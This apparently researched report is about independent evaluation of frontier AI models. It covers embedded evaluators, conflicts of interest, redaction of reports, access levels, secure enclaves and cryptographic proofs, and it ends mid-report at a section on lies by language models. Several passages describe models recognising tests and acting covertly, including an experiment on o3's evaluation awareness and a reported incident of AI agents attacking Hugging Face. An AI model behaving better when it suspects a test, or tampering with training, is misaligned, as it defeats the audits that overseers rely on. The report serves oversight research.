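In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be preferable, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

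Accenture is large, so one client's fee may matter less to it than to a specialist firm with three clients. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a billion-dollar investment gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company has also proposed requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Developers normally pay the evaluators they hire, so this ban must refer to other ties, such as shares, unless someone else pays. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, a rating and assignment system would discourage "evaluator shopping", the practice of picking the most lenient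 evaluator.

Auditors funded by donors don't need fees from developers, but they still depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no funding from frontier developers, yet it can examine their unreleased models only as long as they allow it. Unpaid academics also need developers' permission, and they have less money.

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to use standard terms of engagement that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. A useful disclosure would list the fee, its share of the auditor's income, and any other contracts, shareholdings and donors. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports have rarely included any of this. Disclosure has a limited effect, though, because a reader who learns that a company supplies 40% of an auditor's income knows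 to be cautious but can't tell how far to adjust the result.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods in both directions. Someone who leaves a developer would wait before auditing it, because she might be judging her own or her friends' work. An auditor would wait before joining a company she had audited, because the hope of a well-paid job there could make her lenient. In a field with few experts, long waits would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. A narrower rule could bar a former Anthropic engineer from auditing Anthropic for a year or two but let her audit Google immediately.

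### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. As a first step, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared it with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

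By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In November, Amodei added embedded evaluators to a list of principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

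#### The case for embedding

Amodei's reasoning starts from the weakness of self-reporting. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who works on site can follow decisions as staff make them and ask the engineers why.

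Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds three arguments against testing only the final version of a model. First, some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while the company is using the model internally. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. Third, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo cites the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That behaviour arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

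Apollo Research is an interested party, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its argument about timing applies whoever the embedded evaluator is, and it identifies a real advantage that in-house teams have over ordinary outside auditors. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

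#### Cultural capture

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

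Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. His two points conflict, since the conversations that explain a company's decisions can also start friendships. A company could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators, and the evaluators' own organisation could ask colleagues who never visit the company to review their conclusions.

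Distance from a client doesn't by itself keep auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, and many still filed false reports. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their trial gives some reason to think better incentives can overcome such ties, but random assignment also broke many existing relationships, so the trial doesn't show what would happen to an evaluator who spent two years at one company.

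The comparison with banks is also imperfect because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true as long as the arrangement is voluntary, although a company that expelled evaluators it had so publicly invited would do some damage to its reputation.

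### What the company may remove from the report

Under Amodei's terms, the evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto over publication. Even so, redactions may leave a published report without the evidence behind its conclusions.

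Chiodo said that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", which seems too strong. A full account of how a team bypassed a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same, and few companies would open their training methods to auditors who might publish them. Edwards makes a more modest objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her point is hard to answer because a finding can be unfavourable and its details proprietary, as when an evaluator finds that a company has taken a risky shortcut in training.

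METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is an early example. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than Amodei had described. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR could at least disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

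Readers of such a notice have to trust METR's judgement because they can't test it. That may be acceptable in accounting, where auditors apply settled rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of AI loss of control is too young for this kind of trust. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't point out mistakes or develop better methods.

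A partial remedy is to give different readers different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. A regulator with both versions could check whether the redactions protected secrets or only spared the company embarrassment.

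### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Six days after Amodei's essay, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into reducing AI risks.

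One example was a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident who is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another was an Anthropic employee who had just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

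Gyges argues against METR at greater length, drawing partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

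The complaint about ideology is separate from the one about personal ties. Expecting AI to be catastrophic may make an evaluator too ready to see danger, and having friends at the company may make the same evaluator too slow to report it. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. METR's replies address money and the timing of one appointment, but not friendships. METR could address those through recusal, keeping anyone with a partner, close friend or recent job at a company off the team that assesses it, provided it had enough staff left.

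The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but competitors have an interest in finding fault and in learning how the other's model works.

### Academics and Meta's 2020 election studies

University researchers can avoid relying on audit fees and repeat business, since their employer pays them either way, but they may still depend on the company they study. In a large study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, let outside academics work with its own researchers and run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, the team removed political ads from the feeds of random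 subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

The safeguards were better than in most industry partnerships. Meta did not pay the academics, and Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as fully independent. The academics registered the plans for more than a dozen studies in advance, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. This made it harder to drop an unwelcome result quietly.

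The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who published his account, "Independence by permission", in *Science* in 2023. Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations, as he explained in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*. He objected that the researchers were independent only because Meta allowed them to be.

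Meta influenced the research before there were any results. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say* reports that the company held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds. Its staff also pushed to finish the experiments on users' feeds first, expecting them to show no large effects. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says one could read this as an attempt to weaken the case for regulation with the first headlines. The order of publication can therefore favour a company even if every paper is accurate.

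A company that does not control a paper's text can still publicise its own interpretation of the findings, as Meta did. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented the findings as further evidence that the platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics disagreed with Meta's account of their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

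The researchers answered Wagner's criticism by pointing out that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Participants told Times Higher Education that the project had shown the huge value of such data, but they too warned against repeating the "independence by permission" model. The researchers' final say is a good answer to any suspicion that Meta wrote the results, but it doesn't address the studies that nobody ran because Meta didn't provide the data.

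## What auditors need to see, and how companies can show it safely

The academics who worked with Meta controlled their conclusions but not their data. Auditors of AI models are often in a similar position, because a company can let them publish whatever they find while still controlling what they can see. The company may have good reasons for limiting access, since some of what auditors ask for could do serious harm if it leaked.

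### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for access from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box", for information about how a company built and uses a system.

| Access | What the auditor receives | A question she can answer | A question she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input she sends | How often does the chatbot supply attack code for these 50 tasks? | Would some input she hasn't tried work better? |
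| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close did the model come to giving a harmful answer? | What inside the model produced that probability? |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with permission to retrain the model | Can retraining bring back an ability that safety training hid? | Which training data gave the model that ability? |
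| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, usage records and in-house test results | Did the training data contain the test questions? | How would the model behave in a situation nobody has recorded? |

Grey-box access mainly saves effort. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time. An auditor with black-box access who asks 100 times will usually get between 61 and 79 yeses. An auditor with grey-box access, who can see the model's probabilities, can read the 70% from a single query. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning varies between attempts.

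White-box access lets auditors run new tests. An auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, then use those calculations to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. She can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. This finding matters for any model that customers may retrain or that thieves might steal.

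Outside-the-box information helps an auditor interpret what she sees. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included many TikZ animals, which an auditor can check only by searching the data.

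### Staff, unreleased models and time

An auditor with all four kinds of access may still need help from the people who built the system. After METR, then known as ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said its staff could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such help also makes an audit less independent. An auditor could limit this loss of independence by asking staff how the model works without telling them what she plans to test.

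She may also need a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version refuses to design a pathogen, she can't tell whether it could have done so. And she needs the model before release, while the company can still change its plans.

Time is often the resource auditors lack most. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer audit, though, the company may keep changing the model and release something different from what the auditor tested.

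### Is black-box access enough?

By early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues gave five reasons this was inadequate. There are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which matter, and they can miss hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Their choice of questions can mislead them, so a system may pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A model's explanations of its decisions often don't match how it reached them. Finally, a tester who finds a failure learns little about its cause, and the company may train the model to pass that test without fixing the problem.

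Their main example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might ask whether a chatbot changes its answers for users who say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can compare many pairs of answers, but a clean result covers only the prompts she tried. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. That would be stronger evidence, but auditors may rarely get it, because a capable model that has just processed "I'm a conservative" probably retains that fact somewhere. Retaining it doesn't prove that the model panders.

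Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her company, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, that all five points were wrong. She collects as much historical data as she can, rather than inventing test inputs, and looks at how the system treated real people. In her view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is a job for whoever fixes it. An auditor who also did repairs would have a reason to find problems she could repair. O'Neil doesn't care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

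O'Neil is right about systems that have already made many recorded decisions. If a hiring tool has rejected women at twice the rate of equally qualified men, an auditor can show this from the records without seeing the model's weights. Genuine records also protect against "fairwashing", in which a company shows the auditor an unbiased model while customers get a biased one. But an auditor who can only query the model doesn't have these records. Casper and colleagues class them as "outside-the-box" access, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

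Casper and colleagues are right about questions that records can't settle. An unreleased model has no history of use, and a released one may have helped nobody build a weapon only because no skilled person has tried. Casper and colleagues are also right that auditors sometimes need to look inside a model to find out whether there is a problem, and O'Neil accepts that finding out is the auditor's job. Her standard, that a model consistently passes tests, is weakest when the model can recognise a test.

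### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, makes this ability the main argument for deeper access. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Auditors can't run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, because they have to change the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

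Auditors need to see a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic's staff examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, they found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. The 6.5% is uncertain because methods for interpreting internal activity are imperfect, but an outsider who saw only the text could not have looked for the difference.

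Apollo therefore asks for the model's raw reasoning and internal activations, permission to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some companies can also suppress a model's internal signals of evaluation awareness during tests, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Its broadest request is for parity, meaning that outsiders get whatever access the in-house team used unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from parity, but it is still a sensible default for an auditor who hopes to match the in-house team, because a company can hardly call a tool irrelevant when its own staff rely on it. However, parity does little to help auditors investigate areas that the in-house team hasn't examined either.

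### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels (ALs). These describe what a company provides, while the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed describe how much confidence an audit gives.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including raw reasoning, earlier versions and a helpful-only version; filters can be switched off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, performance of safeguards, brief statements about in-house results | At least 20 business days |
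| AL2 | Adds retraining, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed descriptions of in-house test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity and to the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full in-house reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL1 the minimum under the EU code. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. They add that companies have provided many of its parts at one time or another. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. They relied on public information, so companies may have given more access than they disclosed.

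Researchers draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put a basic form of it under grey-box. An auditor should therefore ask for "permission to retrain the model on our data" rather than "grey-box access".

### Why companies refuse

A leading model's weights cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes them worth stealing. Competitors could also copy the model's design and training methods. Even output probabilities can reveal some of the design, since researchers have used them to work out part of a commercial model's internal structure. Training data may include personal information that privacy law forbids the company to share, and details of the safeguards would help people get around them. EleutherAI, a research group that has built tools for outside evaluation, accepts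 that developers have valid concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property.

Bucknall and colleagues mention a less respectable motive for secrecy about training data, which is to protect the company from copyright claims. Precautions can reduce the risk of theft or a privacy breach, but they don't help a company that fears an auditor's accurate findings. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to competitors, because developers regularly recruit one another's researchers.

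Auditors also need to keep some information confidential, including their test questions. If a company can see the questions, they may end up in its training data, by accident or on purpose, and inflate later scores. Volkswagen built cars that detected the official emissions test, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that it could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the procedure. A good access arrangement therefore has to protect the auditor's confidential information as well as the company's.

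### On-site work and research interfaces

The simplest solution is for the auditor to work in a secure room on the company's computers and take no copies away. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. On-site work can provide full white-box access, but the auditor will remember what she sees, so the company has to rely on vetting and confidentiality agreements. The company also has to pay for supervision, and it can watch her tests. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, though working there doesn't by itself give them access to the weights.

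A research interface lets the auditor work remotely. She might ask the company's servers to retrain the model on 500 examples, or to return its internal activity for one prompt. The servers send back the results, but the weights stay on the servers. She can first develop her code on a mock model. The company still has to refuse some requests, because certain combinations of results would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over these refusals. The company may also insist on reading the auditor's code.

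Companies have used parts of this approach on large models. OpenAI, for example, let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. An interface that offers every white-box method securely is harder to build, and Casper and colleagues described it as an open research problem. Organisations including the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, have deployed audit software built by the nonprofit OpenMined, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025).

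### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from whoever runs the machine. The company can put its model inside and the auditor her questions, and neither sees what the other contributed. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides trust.
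2. The chip produces a "hash" of this software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. The company uploads its model and the auditor uploads her questions, both encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either may hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
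6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed an earlier version in 2024 with an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. People spent most of that time reviewing and approving the work, while the transfer and computing took only 71 seconds.

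In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had used the method with real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The chip maker NVIDIA puts the enclave's extra computing at less than 5%, so legal agreements and code review are again the main costs.

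The technical report includes more caveats than the announcements. Google's engineers found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all the code. Google's own service also verified and signed the attestation. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, and in this pilot the cloud provider was also the company under audit. An auditor with more reason to distrust the developer should ask for a different cloud provider and an independent check of the attestation.

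The pilot also ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many, and it gave AVERI only black-box access. It therefore solved the problem of secret questions but didn't reveal more about the model. The US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on similar infrastructure and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Linking a result to the model that customers use

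Attestation can also show whether customers get the model that the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an enclave publish a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the second enclave compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ. The model's weights and the test questions stay private.

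The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a type of enclave that could not use graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the slower processor accounted for the rest. The researchers expect an enclave with a suitable graphics chip to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. They also had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, so a score for one would not be accurate for the other.

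### Cryptographic proofs

Unlike enclaves, which require everyone to trust the chip maker, zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics. The company publishes a hash of its weights and attaches to each answer a proof that the answer came from the model with that hash. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that models with private weights had reached stated accuracy or fairness scores on public data.

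Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, so the proof needs a way to check multiplication with little computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) reduces each multiplication to one equation. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the weights are (3, 4) and (5, 6). The correct output is (13, 16), because 1×3 + 2×5 = 13 and 1×4 + 2×6 = 16. To check it, the checker picks a number z and turns every pair (a, b) into a + bz. With z = 10, the output becomes 173 and the weights become 43 and 65. Since 1×43 + 2×65 is also 173, the output passes.

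With z = 10, a false output of (23, 15) would pass too, because 23 + 10 × 15 = 173. But with z = 7 it would fail, because it gives 128 while the weights give 125. If z is chosen at random from an enormous range and the company can't predict it, a false output has almost no chance of passing. Further cryptography hides the weights during the check. Wang splits a model into small pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs. He used this design to make a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

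Producing a proof typically multiplies the computing needed by 1,000 or more, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take more than ten days on one machine.

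Anchuri and colleagues propose a spot check that takes milliseconds. The company commits to a record of every internal value behind an answer. The checker picks a random path through the network, from output to input, and recalculates the values along it from the committed weights. If the company secretly used a very different model, the recalculated values almost certainly won't match the record. The method worked on Llama-2-7B, but it reveals some internal values and may miss a small change to the model.

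Some researchers also want to prove how a company trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up times for individual operations on synthetic data, which is much less demanding than proving a real training run. Enclaves are currently more practical for auditing a frontier model, though neither technique shows whether the auditor chose a good test.

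### An access request

A company can easily refuse a general demand for "white-box access", and granting it may not give the auditor what she needs. She can make a stronger case by explaining which question each request would help answer and stating in advance how a refusal would weaken her conclusion.

| Audit question | What the auditor requests | How the company can protect itself | What she can say if it refuses |
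|---|---|---|---|
| Has the hiring tool favoured men over equally qualified women? | A year of decisions, with applicants' sex and qualifications where known; an interview with the engineer who keeps the records | Remove names; keep the records on its own servers | "The tool treated our invented applicants equally." |
| Could the new chatbot help someone carry out a cyberattack? | The unreleased model for at least 20 business days, with and without safeguards; raw reasoning; permission to retrain; in-house test results | Offer a research interface that never releases the weights | "The public version did not help us. We don't know what it could do without its filters." |
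| Does the chatbot behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test? | The ability to edit its reasoning; its internal activity; any tool the in-house team uses to suppress evaluation awareness | Provide a secure room on site | "The chatbot behaved well in tests that it may have recognised." |

The covering letter can set out terms that apply to all three questions:

- Give every model version an identifier, which can be an arbitrary number, and tell us if the version you release differs from the one we tested.
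- Provide any access that your own team used to answer the same question, or explain why we don't need it.
- Name a member of staff who can answer technical questions within one working day.
- Do not record our test questions or use them in training. Where the questions are sensitive, let us run them in an enclave that an independent party has checked.
- Give a written reason for each refusal, and let us publish the refusal alongside our findings.

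## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

A company that won't share its model's weights may instead let the auditor send unlimited queries. This is a reasonable compromise only for audit questions she can answer well from queries alone.

### What a clean set of tests can rule out

Three hundred independent attempts without a failure are fairly strong evidence that a chatbot's safeguards fail less than 1% of the time. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 independent tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With n independent tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

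With a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The tests can't rule out that many failures, though the real number may be zero.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

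The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit each one three times. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But the three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers counted only 24 independent results and gave a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. With 72 independent runs, the interval would have been about 88% to 99%.

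They used a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 tests were really 300 questions asked ten times each. If the repeats always agreed (ρ = 1), she would have only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%. If ρ were 0.5, she would have about 545 and a bound of 0.55%.

The bound also covers only the kind of use that the auditor sampled. An auditor who asks three thousand polite questions in English learns little about how the chatbot responds in Hindi or to a determined attacker. A model that detects a test may behave better than it does with customers. The company may also change the model after the test. Finally, the bound assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If her grading software misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

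Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems. Even when the calculation is valid, few auditors could run three million tests, so auditors worried about rare failures have good reason to ask whether access to the model's internals could replace some of them.

### Level curves

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off by simulating audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the model's output alone, through its raw scores or word probabilities, to its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output). They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the auditor's "detector".

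The detector is a small neural network that learns to answer the audit question from what the auditor can see. The researchers trained a detector 64 times for each combination of the three resources and tested the detectors on cases not used in training. They could then draw level curves, which connect combinations that give equally good audits.

Suppose an auditor does equally well with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer or with 1,000 queries and no access to hidden layers. Both combinations lie on the same level curve of audit performance, so she can make up for losing access to the layer by using ten times as many queries. If the curves run parallel to the axis for some resource, having more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

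| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Parameters in the detector | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
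| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the auditor estimates the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool accepts 40% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, and rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that some classifiers were much fairer than others. They used 1,155 of these to train detectors and 253 to test them.

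Larger detectors reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the detector had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access matters little here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. Her main problem is sampling error. If a tool accepts half of each group, an estimate of the gap has a standard error of 0.50 with two people per group and 0.10 with 50 people per group.

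Computing power mattered partly because of the researchers' method. An auditor can estimate the gap by subtracting one average from the other, which takes almost no computing. The researchers instead used detectors that had to learn the task from examples, and with 100 queries these received 5,450 numbers at a time. The parameter limits left the smallest detectors with layers only one or two neurons wide, so it is unsurprising that larger ones did better.

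### Manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a company could hide that its tool rejects a certain applicant by reporting the response to a similar applicant whom the tool accepts. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and paired each honest response with a manipulated one. The manipulated response came from a similar input for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

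They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Detectors that saw only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had, because a "yes" looks the same for every applicant. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. These details may not match the auditor's query. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger detectors rarely helped.

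How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the classifier's confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. A developer who could also fake the hidden layers might fool even an auditor with full access, although faking them is harder than changing a prediction.

### Lies by language models

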